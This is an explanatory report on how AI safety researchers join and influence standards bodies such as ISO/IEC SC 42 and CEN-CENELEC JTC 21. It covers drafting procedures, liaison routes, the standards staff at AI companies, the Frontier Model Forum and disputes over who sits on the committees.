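# How AI safety researchers take part in standards bodies, and what it costs them

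## How standards bodies work and why safety researchers were asked to join them

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, definitions, test methods or procedures for many organisations to use in common. Standards specify the Wi-Fi protocol, the dimensions of shipping containers and, less obviously, the routines factories follow to keep track of their effect on the environment. Standards bodies write and approve these documents through a formal procedure that aims at consensus. The literature also calls them standards-setting organisations (SSOs) or standards development organisations (SDOs). Standards are voluntary in themselves, but laws refer to them, buyers write them into contracts and auditors check companies against them, so a standard can determine what a legal duty requires in practice.

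The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on artificial intelligence, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), since 2017. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC run a joint committee, JTC 21, which writes standards to support the EU's AI Act. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, also writes AI standards. Since 2019, people who work on AI governance have urged AI safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, to help draft these standards. Some of the same people have warned that committee work takes up a lot of a safety researcher's valuable time. Whether joining is worth that time depends largely on the kind of standard and how the drafting procedure works.

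### Standards that firms want, and standards that limit harm

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019), a report written at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, sorts standards by what firms gain from following them. Cihon uses the term "network standards" for those that firms have good reason to adopt and no reason to abandon. Phone manufacturers, for example, agree on a protocol because a phone is worth more if it can call every other phone. Cihon uses the term "enforced standards" for those that limit harm to other people, such as pollution. A firm that quietly ignores a pollution limit saves money whatever its competitors do, so these standards need compliance checks backed by rewards or penalties.

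Both network standards and enforced standards can apply to a product or to a process, meaning the way an organisation works. ISO 9001, on quality management, is a network standard for a process because it makes suppliers in different countries easier to contract with. ISO 26262, on functional safety in road vehicles, is an enforced standard for a process because carmakers need it to satisfy safety regulations.

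Enforced standards can spread widely. Cihon's main example is ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, which had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though certifying a single facility could cost more than $100,000. Firms paid because the certificate improved their standing with environmental regulators. These figures measure uptake, though, not how much pollution fell, and Cihon grants that the standard has not solved the larger environmental problems.

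Cihon concluded that companies have less incentive to develop an AI standard the further its subject is from an ordinary sale. Companies will send people to write standards that help AI products work together, whether or not safety researchers take part. But basic research isn't sold by the unit, and no customer asks to see the safety procedure behind it, so Cihon thought a safety standard for research was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. The standards under development in January 2019 fit this fairly well. SC 42's two drafts covered terminology and a framework for describing machine-learning systems. IEEE was further along and had a project on fail-safe design, P7009, which Cihon thought researchers with long-term concerns should watch.

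### From proposal to published standard

Suppose a country wants an international standard for testing whether an AI system's safeguards hold up under deliberate attack. ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the general rules for developing one, and JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, adds a supplement.

The country's national standards body fills in a form, supplies a first draft or at least an outline, and names a project leader. The committee's participating members, the national bodies active in its work, then normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four of them must promise to send experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more participating members. If too few promise experts, there can be one further four-week call for volunteers, and the proposal fails if there are still not enough.

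If the proposal passes, a working group drafts the text. National bodies appoint its members individually, but the members act in a personal capacity, without instructions to defend a national position. The group works by consensus until it has a draft it is willing to send to the full committee.

The participating national bodies then have eight weeks by default, and at most 16, to comment on the draft. Each usually has a national mirror committee, a group at home that follows the international committee and decides the country's comments and votes. The international committee must respond to every comment, and it circulates further drafts until its chair judges that there is consensus. Consensus means that no important group with a stake in the matter maintains an objection to a point of substance, so it doesn't require unanimity. The leadership must hear sustained opposition and try in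 good faith to resolve it, but if it cannot, it may record the objection and proceed. A researcher who holds a minority view about a safety risk therefore has a right to be heard but cannot block the draft.

Next comes the enquiry stage, a 12-week vote of all national bodies, including those that took no part in the drafting. The draft passes if two thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. A country that votes no must give technical reasons or its vote does not count. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise a revised version usually goes to a final six-week vote under the same thresholds. By then the technical content is fixed, and the committee files any further comments for the next revision.

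ISO offers its committees tracks of 18, 24 and 36 months to publication, with the enquiry draft due after 8, 12 and 24 months respectively. In ISO's planning chart, these periods begin when the members approve the proposal. A project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months is automatically cancelled unless it receives an extension, which is allowed once and for up to a year. For technologies that are still immature, ISO/IEC also allow an optional preliminary stage of up to 24 months before the proposal vote. A topic that went through the full preliminary stage, the proposal vote and the slowest track would take a little over five years.

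Anyone who wants to change what a standard requires has the most room to do so in the first 8 to 24 months, while the working group is still writing. After that, an outsider is asking for amendments to a text that experts from several countries have already agreed on. A first edition can go up to five years before the committee has to review it, though the committee may revise it sooner. Other bodies differ in detail, but the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, finds the same six broad stages at ISO, the British Standards Institution (BSI), IEEE and the International Telecommunication Union.

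### How a voluntary document acquires legal force

In the United States, standards usually become compulsory through incorporation by reference, when a law or regulation points to an existing standard and requires compliance with it. In a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung described the typical order of events. Safety experts in an industry informally converge on good practice, a private standards body turns part of that practice into a standard, and if the government later decides to regulate, it can cite that standard. They cautioned that this may not be the best way to regulate a technology, and listed drawbacks including the heavy presence of industry employees in the drafting, weak democratic accountability, and prices that often run to hundreds of dollars a copy.

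The European Union first passes a law in general terms and then asks the standards bodies for the details. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023; updated by Holtman and Emborg in 2025) describe the steps for the AI Act: the European Commission issues a request, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes a draft under its own rules for experts, the national bodies comment and vote, and the two organisations publish the result. The Commission then assesses whether the standard matches the request and the law. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard then carries a presumption of conformity, which means that courts and market authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard and interpret the law itself, but it then loses that presumption.

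Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, leaves much to the drafters of standards. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but leaves open who judges and to whom the risk must be acceptable. Pouget and colleagues note that a standard could settle both questions. In food safety, experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million, and a laboratory can test for it. They doubt that anyone can do the same for a field as varied and young as AI, and expect the standards to prescribe a process of expert judgement instead. The working group would then decide who judges and on what evidence, which gives safety researchers a strong reason to care who its members are.

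Trade rules spread standards across borders. Cihon explains that a World Trade Organization agreement requires member states to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. However, the agreement covers only products and the processes closely tied to them, so it would not spread a standard on fundamental AI research. Research standards would need outside help to spread, and they are also the kind that most needs outside help to get written.

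### The ways in

People usually join through a national mirror committee. The American committee that mirrors SC 42 belongs to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, and the British one is BSI's ART/1. When Cihon wrote, the American committee was open to any US national whom the standards would materially affect, for a fee of several hundred to several thousand dollars a year depending on affiliation. Members help decide how their country votes and what comments it makes on each draft. In 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on the American committee, and the British one had none. A 2024 copy of the American committee's public page, INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants, along with John Deere and Lockheed Martin. These are mostly large companies with products to sell,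 as the theory of incentives would predict.

Joining a mirror committee can also lead to a place in a working group, because the national body nominates the group's experts. These experts write the text of the standard, which gives them the most direct influence available, but they are expected to work steadily. The convenor, who heads the working group, must report members who are persistently inactive. If their national body gives no satisfactory answer, they lose their place and cannot return to that group for a year. ISO/IEC also let a convenor invite a guest with relevant expertise to up to two meetings, and the guest has to become a registered member only if needed for longer. This may be the most useful rule for a researcher who has one valuable contribution to make and little time away from the laboratory.

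Organisations, but not individuals, can become liaisons. A liaison has no vote, but its comments are treated the same as a country's. Category A liaisons work with the whole committee. They may propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups, and those experts can lead projects. Category C liaisons take part in a single working group and cannot lead projects. Category B is for intergovernmental organisations that want to be kept informed. Participating members admit liaisons by a two-thirds vote.

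In 2019 Cihon recommended this route to the Partnership on AI, a forum that leading AI companies had founded. By June 2026 ISO listed the Partnership among 26 category A liaisons to SC 42. The others include MLCommons, which builds AI benchmarks, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation. None of the 26 is an institute devoted mainly to AI safety research, partly because a category A liaison must be a non-profit with members across the world or a broad region. A small research group with no members does not qualify, so its staff have to take part through an association or a mirror committee.

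IEEE was much easier to join. As of 2019, a person could join most of its AI working groups by writing to express interest, without going through a national body. One exception was a certification programme open only to people from organisations that paid for an advanced membership. Cihon still judged SC 42 the better long-term investment, because at the time he could find governments that had written ISO standards into regulation but none that had done so with IEEE standards.

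A researcher can submit written comments on a draft without taking a committee seat or doing any further work. At the enquiry stage, according to ISO, national bodies make the draft available to the widest possible range of people in their countries and base their votes on the responses. But by then the text is nearly finished, and the mirror committee decides which objections to pass on.

Researchers can also write the document elsewhere and submit it afterwards. The C programming language began at Bell Laboratories and PDF at Adobe, and both later became ISO standards. JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations put a finished specification to a vote of the national bodies, and over a hundred standards had been adopted this way when Cihon wrote. The general ISO/IEC rules include a lighter process, in which a committee can adopt an external document by simple majority after an eight-week ballot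 but must convert or withdraw it within six years.

This suits researchers, who write benchmarks and software libraries anyway. Cihon observed that such work need not take any time beyond the research itself. Turning the result into an international standard does take effort. When Microsoft wanted ISO to adopt its Open XML file format, it placed its own experts on several national committees, and they influenced the discussion at the ISO committee. An author without contacts on those committees will probably have a harder time getting a specification adopted, even a good one.

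### The call to take part, and its footnote

Cihon argued that researchers should join standards bodies because anyone who wants to change a standard generally has to argue on technical grounds, which researchers are good at. Committee members can also help write rules with legal effect while continuing their research. Experts who join a regulatory agency usually have to give up research, and those who testify to a legislature give advice that others may ignore. Cihon urged researchers to join soon because he expected AI committees to become more political, like those setting standards for 5G mobile networks, over which governments were by then openly competing.

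Drawing on the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli, he listed four things needed for influence in a standards body: technical expertise, financial resources, timely information, and knowledge of how the institution works. He thought AI researchers already had the first two but did not know what was happening inside the committees or how to intervene. He proposed building that knowledge inside AI laboratories or through partner organisations, joining the mirror committees and working groups, and using the liaison route.

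He also suggested standards that safety researchers might write. One was a process standard under which a team would complete a checklist before starting a piece of research. The checklist would record an exact specification of the system, the steps taken to make it robust and how the team would check its behaviour. Another was a shared way to measure what AI systems can do, which later safety rules or international agreements could use.

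The argument is plausible, but it rests mostly on institutional design and on precedents in other industries. Cihon wrote that an individual researcher's participation could be "quite impactful" but gave no case in which an AI researcher had changed a standard. In his footnotes, he conceded that technical reasoning does not lead to one correct text, because several versions may be technically sound and favour different parties. He also reported, from correspondence with a standards scholar, that no academic work had looked at how companies lobby ISO/IEC or IEEE. So in 2019 nobody could say how much influence a lone expert's arguments would have against a company with people on five national committees.

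Three years later O'Keefe and colleagues renewed the call, particularly out of concern about transformative AI, meaning systems powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. They proposed finding technical measures that make a catastrophic failure less likely, then making sure that the leading developers adopt them, for instance by legal mandate. Standards would connect these two steps. If safety researchers discovered a method that worked but no respected body existed to turn it into a standard, lawmakers might never adopt it. Since such bodies take years to build, O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to start before the methods were ready. They asked safety researchers to consider joining standards bodies and serving on the relevant committees, and they called for a study of whether the existing bodies were good enough or AI safety needed a new one.

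O'Keefe and colleagues put their reservations in footnotes. In footnote 13, they say that standard-setting is slow and expensive and may not always be worth it. In footnote 14, attached to the sentence inviting researchers onto committees, they say that researchers' involvement is not an obvious good. They call these researchers' time "very valuable" and warn against moving it to other work without good reason. The opportunity cost is the value of the research that committee work displaces.

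Cihon replied in the comments under the post. He agreed with footnote 14 and suggested that AI laboratories employ dedicated staff to follow the standards bodies. He also said that standards have trouble influencing the leading organisations in a field, because they are best at spreading good practice from those organisations to everyone else. Improving the minimum level of practice is worthwhile, but this limitation weakens the case for sending the most inventive safety researchers, whose unfinished ideas are the least suitable material for a standard. Much of the work is writing down what specialists already agree on, which other people may be able to do if a specialist checks the result.

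None of these authors estimated the hours. Cihon came closest, writing that formal standards work requires "some time commitment". The ISO/IEC rules set limits in weeks and months, which give little indication of how much of a person's week the work takes. Under those rules, a researcher could do as little as attend two meetings as a guest or as much as spend three years drafting and answering comments.

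## Standards staff at technology companies and AI developers

In his 2022 comment, Cihon proposed dedicated staff modelled on those at large companies. These standards monitors would read drafts, attend meetings and bring in a safety researcher only when a question needed one. A monitor could invite a researcher to a single meeting, or circulate a planned submission inside the company for researchers to comment on. Cihon added that individuals might do the same job for the wider safety community, as Tony Barrett had done with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

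Qualcomm, the chip maker, has a team that goes to AI standards meetings and works out where the company needs to be present and what compliance will involve. Etienne Chaponniere, Qualcomm's vice president of technical standards, described the team at a panel in India in February 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). Qualcomm comes from telecoms, where a company can't ship a product that ignores the standard, because the product has to work with everyone else's. Chaponniere said that AI safety standards, by contrast, usually trail the products. A company that has only ever made AI models could therefore ship them without a standards team.

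### From a new draft to a filed comment

In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising a post close to Cihon's model, *Agent Standards Specialist, Global Affairs*. It covers standards for AI agents, systems that take actions for a user across the internet. These standards deal with, for example, how an agent proves whom it is acting for and how the user withdraws the agent's permission. This subject is narrower than AI safety as a whole, but the same routine would work for a draft standard on testing dangerous capabilities.

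The monitor first has to find out that a draft exists. OpenAI wants its specialist to cover the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, which writes internet protocols), the World Wide Web Consortium, NIST, ISO and several others. A monitor would naturally watch for ISO drafts from a national mirror committee, which needs part of the eight-week comment period to agree on what to send. A monitor who hears about the draft in week six has little time left to consult a researcher.

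Staff who monitor standards work then sort the drafts, since most don't need a safety researcher. OpenAI asks its standards specialist to recommend whether the company should lead a piece of work, shape it, monitor it, oppose it or decline to take part. The recommendation depends on the maturity of the technology, the quality of the venue's governance, strategic leverage, readiness to implement the result, and company priorities. These criteria are reasonable for a business, but they don't include how much harm a standard might prevent. Unless safety ranks high among the company's priorities, staff who follow them could use a safety researcher's limited time on a standard with little bearing on safety, such as a payment protocol.

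The monitor consults subject experts about the remaining drafts. OpenAI's specialist works with the security and product teams and turns their designs into specification text. Those teams keep control of the threat models and safeguards, while the specialist plans, drafts and negotiates. OpenAI doesn't want technical teams to do standards work "on top of their core jobs", which is almost exactly Cihon's aim. If a written answer isn't enough, ISO/IEC's rule on guests allows the single visit he proposed.

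The monitor then needs permission to submit. At OpenAI, seven departments take part in the review: product, security, engineering, legal, compliance, global affairs and sales. The specialist also keeps track of the company's mandates and "red lines". Working-group experts nominally act in a personal capacity, but an employee may still have instructions from an employer. If a safety researcher at a company with a procedure like OpenAI's wanted to tell a committee that a test the company relies on is easy to fool, the comment might have to go through seven departments before any outsider read it. A researcher who joins a mirror committee independently doesn't need this review, but has to do the paperwork without help.

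Finally, the monitor reports back. OpenAI wants its product teams to hear about outside requirements before these become "blockers". Google DeepMind's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* (2026), an advert posted in July, includes the similar duty of turning emerging standards into practices for product launches and compliance. Researchers instead need to know whether the committee accepted their point and, if not, why. A monitor can usually find this in the committee's replies to comments. OpenAI also asks for decision records and handover notes, so that the work does not depend on one person.

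This arrangement relies on the person monitoring drafts to notice when one needs a researcher. Employers look for quite different backgrounds in that person. Waymo, the self-driving car company, has advertised for a standards lead with at least seven years' experience in standards bodies. Google DeepMind asks for ten years in public policy, communications or government affairs, three of them focused on technical AI governance, frontier AI safety or technology policy. It prefers experience with standards bodies but does not require it. OpenAI wants someone who has written specifications and understands internet identity protocols. A policy specialist or a protocol engineer may not notice that a harmless-looking definition excludes a type of failure that safety researchers worry about. Sending researchers more drafts would reduce that risk but take up more of their time.

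### Who was in the room, according to fifty interviews

In 2019 Google and Microsoft were the only leading AI organisations on either the American or the British mirror committee. Cihon also reported that IEEE's AI working groups had very few volunteers from leading organisations, though he based this on observing one group and interviewing the chair of another. He thought large firms might already have standards teams, but that these probably focused on products rather than research. OpenAI's charter mentioned sharing research on standards, but only for a later period when the company would publish less of its other work.

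For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 study from the University of Oxford, Roberts and Ziosi held 50 semi-structured interviews with experts on AI standards. They used fairness in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a case for judging how well international standards bodies can deal with advanced AI. They asked about the existing standards, whether these suit advanced AI, and whether the standards bodies or another institution should fill the gaps.

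Roberts and Ziosi chose interviewees from as wide a range of positions as possible, a method called maximum variation sampling. Some wrote standards in the traditional bodies, some worked for competing institutions such as business consortia, and others adopted standards in government or the private sector. Roberts and Ziosi wanted this range because people who write standards know the procedure best but also have an interest in their own institution writing more of them. They held 50 interviews because a more varied group requires more of them before new ones stop adding much.

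A sample of this kind can show what problems exist but is poor for measuring how common they are. Roberts and Ziosi write of "some" or "multiple" interviewees without giving counts, so their findings on participation are reports from insiders rather than survey results. An ISO research grant supported the work, which is a reason for some caution about their conclusion that standards bodies still have a role but, if anything, makes their criticisms of ISO's process more credible.

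One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable in the process. On ISO's two faster tracks, the draft for the enquiry vote is due within a year. If that estimate is right, a researcher who joined at the start of such a project would still be learning the procedure when the text left the working group. That would be a reason to prefer Cihon's model, because a monitor learns the procedure once and can use it on every later project.

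Other interviewees said that people who take part only occasionally slow the committee down. Newcomers reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed, and some misunderstood the procedure. A researcher sent to a single meeting could cause the same delays. A monitor can reduce this problem by explaining beforehand what the committee has already settled, but the researcher then has to make time for the briefing as well as the meeting.

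Participation was also uneven across countries and types of organisation. SC 42 had 45 participating countries and 25 observers, and one interviewee called its work the most diverse standards process they had been involved in. But interviewees said that civil society organisations, small and medium-sized companies and Global South countries were underrepresented because participating takes money and time. Global North countries sent far larger delegations, and Global South countries often abstained from votes because they had taken less part in the discussion.

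Certain large technology companies had considerable influence. Some interviewees said these companies use their international operations to place experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote in ISO/IEC, so a company that helps shape the positions of several countries can influence several votes. Microsoft had done this years earlier with Open XML. But a company with experts on five committees would be trying to sway only five votes out of 45 among SC 42's participating members, and those experts would still have to persuade their colleagues at home. The voting thresholds are shares of the votes cast, however, so abstentions by other countries make those five votes count for more. Having experts on several committees also gives the company early warning of objections.

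The study's best-known figure needs the most care because it comes from a single interviewee and nobody had measured the hours. Roberts and Ziosi quote this person contrasting people who spend "80 hours a week in standardisation", on large salaries from Big Tech, with civil society experts who struggle to manage five. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* cites the same page of the study but states that Big Tech staff "attend up to 80 hours a week", without mentioning an interviewee. Eighty hours a week is more than eleven hours every day, including weekends, so the interviewee may well have been exaggerating. The contrast between paid full-time staff and overstretched volunteers fits what others said in the interviews, but the ratio of 80 to 5 is not reliable enough to use in calculations.

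### Why OpenAI was absent and what changed

Not all the companies that build the most advanced models shared the big companies' influence. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several of them, including OpenAI, were largely absent from the formal standards bodies. These companies had no tradition of taking part and, according to the interviewees, little time or incentive to learn. A language model works without an international standard on bias or safety, whereas the internet can't function without shared protocols. The companies preferred faster-moving institutions that produce documents resembling standards, which is what one would expect from Cihon's distinction between network and enforced standards.

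By February 2026 OpenAI had an AI Standards Lead, Esther Tetruashvily, who spoke on the panel in India. She said that customers have their own procedures for managing risk and need a common language to match them with OpenAI's. The later advert was for a second kind of post, an agent specialist, with a salary of $171,000 to $280,000 plus equity. OpenAI also advertised for a *Research Program Manager, Governance*, who may focus on standards or other areas, depending on experience and the team's needs.

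These posts mean that the interviewees' picture of OpenAI is at least partly out of date. They also support the interviewees' explanation. Agents that log in to other companies' websites and pay for things need shared protocols, much as phones do, so OpenAI now has an ordinary commercial reason to send people to the bodies that write them. Some of those protocols matter for safety because they determine whether a user can revoke an agent's authority or trace what it did. But an expert hired to negotiate login protocols isn't there to argue for better tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

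Google DeepMind has a different motive, legal compliance, according to Joslyn Barnhart, who works there on standards and governance. She told the same panel that lawmakers had already referred to standards that did not yet exist, and that Google DeepMind needed them in order to comply. Companies like hers "have not invested heavily in the standard space in the past," she said, but standards were now an utmost priority. The post Google DeepMind advertised five months later includes work with ISO and INCITS, the American body behind the mirror committee. It also covers government evaluations of models, rules for auditors and round tables with policymakers. The post pays $228,000 to $248,000 in the United States, plus a bonus and equity.

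Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has called for a US-led framework for testing frontier models (the most advanced ones) as a starting point for international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* noted that China may see no reason to follow an American body.

Microsoft, by contrast, already had experience on the committees. Amanda Craig, who leads AI public policy in its Office of Responsible AI, told the panel that Microsoft has an internal Responsible AI Standard for its product, engineering and sales staff. She wants outside standards to serve the same purpose between companies, for instance by specifying what a model's developer must do about a risk and what the company building an application on the model must do. A company that has already answered such questions internally can bring a worked-out text to a committee.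 It also has an interest in getting its own answers adopted.

There is less evidence about Anthropic. A job advert it had online in December 2025 listed "standards harmonization" among the aims of a post managing safety partnerships with governments and outside organisations. Standards are therefore part of at least one job there, but it is unclear whether anyone at the company follows the committees full time.

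### Passing an audit and writing the rules

Several of these companies say they are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, but certification does not mean that a company helped write the standard. The International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025) explains that an organisation following the standard must show it can evaluate and reduce risks, keep good documentation of its data and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check whether it does so. Tetruashvily told the panel that OpenAI had just obtained certification, and Roberts and Ziosi cite announcements by Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and the Indian company Infosys.

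A company becomes certified by satisfying auditors that it follows a finished standard. It does not need a seat on the committee that wrote the standard, and passing the audit does not change the text. An expert can also help draft a standard while working for an employer that never seeks certification. The two activities call for different staff. When Anthropic advertised for a compliance specialist, the job was to prepare for outside assessors and build systems to manage audits, including those for ISO 27001, an information security standard. The duties did not include negotiating the wording of a future standard on model evaluations.

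Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for the Singapore government, pointed out on the panel that OpenAI had no legal obligation to get certified, and suggested that companies do it to stand out. Certification provides some information about safety, because an outsider has checked that a company has procedures and follows them, but under a management standard the organisation decides much of the substance itself. Chris Meserole, who directs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, said that ISO/IEC 42001 suits a certain class of AI very well, but he wants separate standards for the risks particular to frontier models.

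### Pooling the work in the Frontier Model Forum

A company that doesn't want to follow every committee can share the work with others. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum is an industry-supported non-profit, and the first of its three mandates is to identify best practices and support the development of standards for frontier AI safety and security. It concentrates on severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and draws on its member firms for expertise. In principle, one person at the Forum can read a draft for all the members and consult the best-qualified researcher at any of them, so the companies don't each have to put the same questions to their own staff.

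The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) is an example of a pooled submission. It responds to NIST's outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The Forum said that tests for frontier models differ a good deal from tests for narrower systems. Advanced models may have capabilities in biology and cybersecurity that could lead to sudden, large and irreversible harm, so test designers often do far more threat modelling, which means working out who might misuse a system and how. The Forum asked NIST to highlight more clearly how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of such models. This is the kind of technical point safety researchers were supposed to contribute, and the companies could make it without each filing its own paper.

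The Forum also takes part in the formal bodies' events. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *ISO/IEC AI workshop sessions* lists Meserole among the speakers. Another listed speaker co-founded Numalis, a small French company, in 2015. It sells software for checking the robustness of AI systems, and he edits the ISO/IEC 24029 series, on how to validate robustness. In 2019 Cihon had singled out SC 42's early work on the robustness of neural networks as probably the best place for safety researchers to get involved. The editor of the standards on that subject came from a specialist firm that sells tools for the same task, so the firm has a good reason to pay for his time and a stake in the result.

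The most direct link between frontier safety and a formal standard is INCITS project 594, a new American project to develop a framework for managing the unique risks of frontier AI. In June 2026, *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join. The framework is meant to cover the whole risk management process, including for biological threats and cyberattacks. Meserole endorsed the project in the announcement, and ANSI scheduled him to chair a July session on it with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley.

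The drafters can build on existing company frameworks for frontier risk. The Frontier Model Forum traces these back to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework. More than a dozen companies had followed by the time the Forum wrote, including all its members. Meserole told the panel in India that such practices should now "graduate" into formal standards, which is the route from informal agreement to standard that O'Keefe and colleagues described. The resulting standards could matter soon because, as Meserole pointed out, some US states require frontier developers to have a framework but don't specify what should be in it.

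The companies that wrote the frameworks would also be subject to the standard, which gives them a reason to keep it close to what they already do. An audience member in India asked how the public could know that the industry wouldn't create a standard it could easily meet. Barnhart answered that regulators would not accept a vague, lowest-common-denominator standard as evidence that a company had complied with the law. That answer is fair for Europe, where the Commission assesses a standard before citing it, but weaker for a voluntary American standard, at least until a legislature or regulator decides whether to rely on it. Until then, the main protection is for people from outside the industry to join the committee and object.

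Another drawback of pooling is that a joint submission normally contains only what all the members can accept. A researcher who thinks every member's framework has the same gap will have trouble raising it in a Forum comment. Roberts and Ziosi also count the Forum among the bodies whose guidance often works like a formal standard. Their interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of such documents, and they warn that companies can choose the rules they like best. Roberts and Ziosi would prefer standards bodies to work with these faster institutions and leave the newest technical questions to them.

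### The missing records

There is little evidence on whether company standards staff make a difference. Roberts and Ziosi turned to interviews partly because there is very little public data on how standards are developed. For many institutions, the public can't find out which organisations or people proposed a standard and helped draft it. There is also no public dataset of who has adopted which standard. ANSI's announcement of project 594, for example, names the chair of the INCITS committee and quotes Meserole, but doesn't identify who proposed the project or who is writing the text.

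OpenAI and Google DeepMind give salaries and duties in their job adverts, and their staff explained on the panel why standards matter to them. But the adverts and panel remarks don't include how many drafts a monitor reads in a year, how many go to a safety researcher, how long the researcher spends on each, or how often a committee changes its text as a result. An advert also describes only the job the employer has in mind, and the person hired may spend most of the week on product launches.

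In the same 2022 comment, Cihon asked organisations to publish blog posts and specifications about their standards work, so that outsiders could scrutinise it and researchers would have data on whether it was effective, a question he called challenging. For a company with a monitor, a basic record would need only the comments it submitted, the committee's replies and the hours its researchers spent.

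## The European committee writing standards for the AI Act

Members of JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, agree to keep drafts and discussions confidential, so a researcher on it could not easily publish such a record. CEN and CENELEC set the committee up in June 2021, almost two years before the Commission formally asked them for standards. The standards it is writing for the AI Act concern high-risk systems, such as those that schools, employers, courts and operators of critical infrastructure use. They cover subjects including risk management, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. A separate code of practice deals with general-purpose models, so JTC 21 isn't the obvious place for someone who works on the misuse of frontier models. But its drafters can settle what Article 9 means by an "acceptable" risk, and many safety researchers would have views on that question.

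### How an expert gets in, and on what terms

Most experts take part as they do at ISO, through a national mirror committee that their organisation typically pays to join. Pouget and colleagues note that neither CEN nor CENELEC pays these experts or reimburses their travel. Some grants exist for academics, small firms and civil society, but experts without one need an employer willing to cover the costs or have to pay themselves.

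The code of conduct requires experts to "work for the net benefit of the European community", which can mean setting aside their employer's preferences. In principle, a company's safety researcher could rely on this duty to argue for a test that their employer dislikes. Outsiders can't see whether anyone does so, and insiders' accounts are not encouraging. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards for its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*. One described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Consultants on the committee don't have to declare publicly which client is paying them.

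The confidentiality rules, as written, are narrower than some members think. The European Commission described them in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Working documents should stay within the bodies that cooperate in CEN and CENELEC's work. Participants also promise that if they use information from a meeting that is not in the official minutes, they will not reveal another participant's identity or employer without consent. Many policy seminars have a similar rule, and many committee members mention their seat on LinkedIn. Yet one member from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the rules were so broad they prevented even discussing who was on the committee.

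The rule on documents complicates Cihon's idea of a standards monitor, because the monitor must find out whether the company's safety researchers may see a JTC 21 draft before showing it to them. Experts also assign CEN and CENELEC the exploitation rights in their contributions. The original copyright holder may keep using the material as long as this does not harm the exploitation of the common work. A researcher who proposes a test method to the committee can therefore usually still publish the method, but not the draft that contains it.

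An EU regulation entitles four European organisations to take part without going through a national committee. They represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions, and they receive EU money for their standards work but have no vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important subjects in the request. A representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting everyone's feedback while taking an active part in meetings is a full-time job. No organisation has a similar entitlement to speak for AI safety research, so a safety institute has to go through a national body or work with one of the four.

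The Commission has seven officials registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They advise on what the law requires and point out problems in drafts, but they do not vote or write the text.

### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of members. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for one, got no answer, and so made its own list of 143 people. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55 per cent of the list. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 from civil society, and 29 from none of these groups. Neither this list nor the Commission's figures count AI safety researchers separately, and they could be among the academics, the civil society members or the company staff.

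The group compiled the list by searching LinkedIn for variants of "JTC21". It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as members, and found a few more through conference biographies and similar pages. It could not confirm every membership, but several insiders said the list seemed accurate. Some kinds of members are probably more likely than others to mention the committee online, although the group saw no reason to assume so. A consultant can win clients by advertising a seat, while a civil servant gains little from doing so, which would make consultants look more numerous than they are. Some companies, though, may prefer their staff not to mention the committee.

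The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. Official counts range from about 200 to about 300, so CEO's list covers roughly half to 70 per cent of the members. It includes 78 people from companies and consultancies. If none of the missing members came from business, those 78 would make up only 39 per cent of the committee, even at the lowest count of 200. Some of the missing members probably do come from business, but the list alone cannot prove that business has a majority.

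The Commission has given conflicting accounts of who takes part. In that January 2025 response, it acknowledged that industry was "the majority of participants" and defended this as natural for highly technical documents. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire from a task group of the committee and said the results showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, which the public cannot open. The Commission also said that it held no official statistics and that the platform's membership list gives only the national body that appointed each person.

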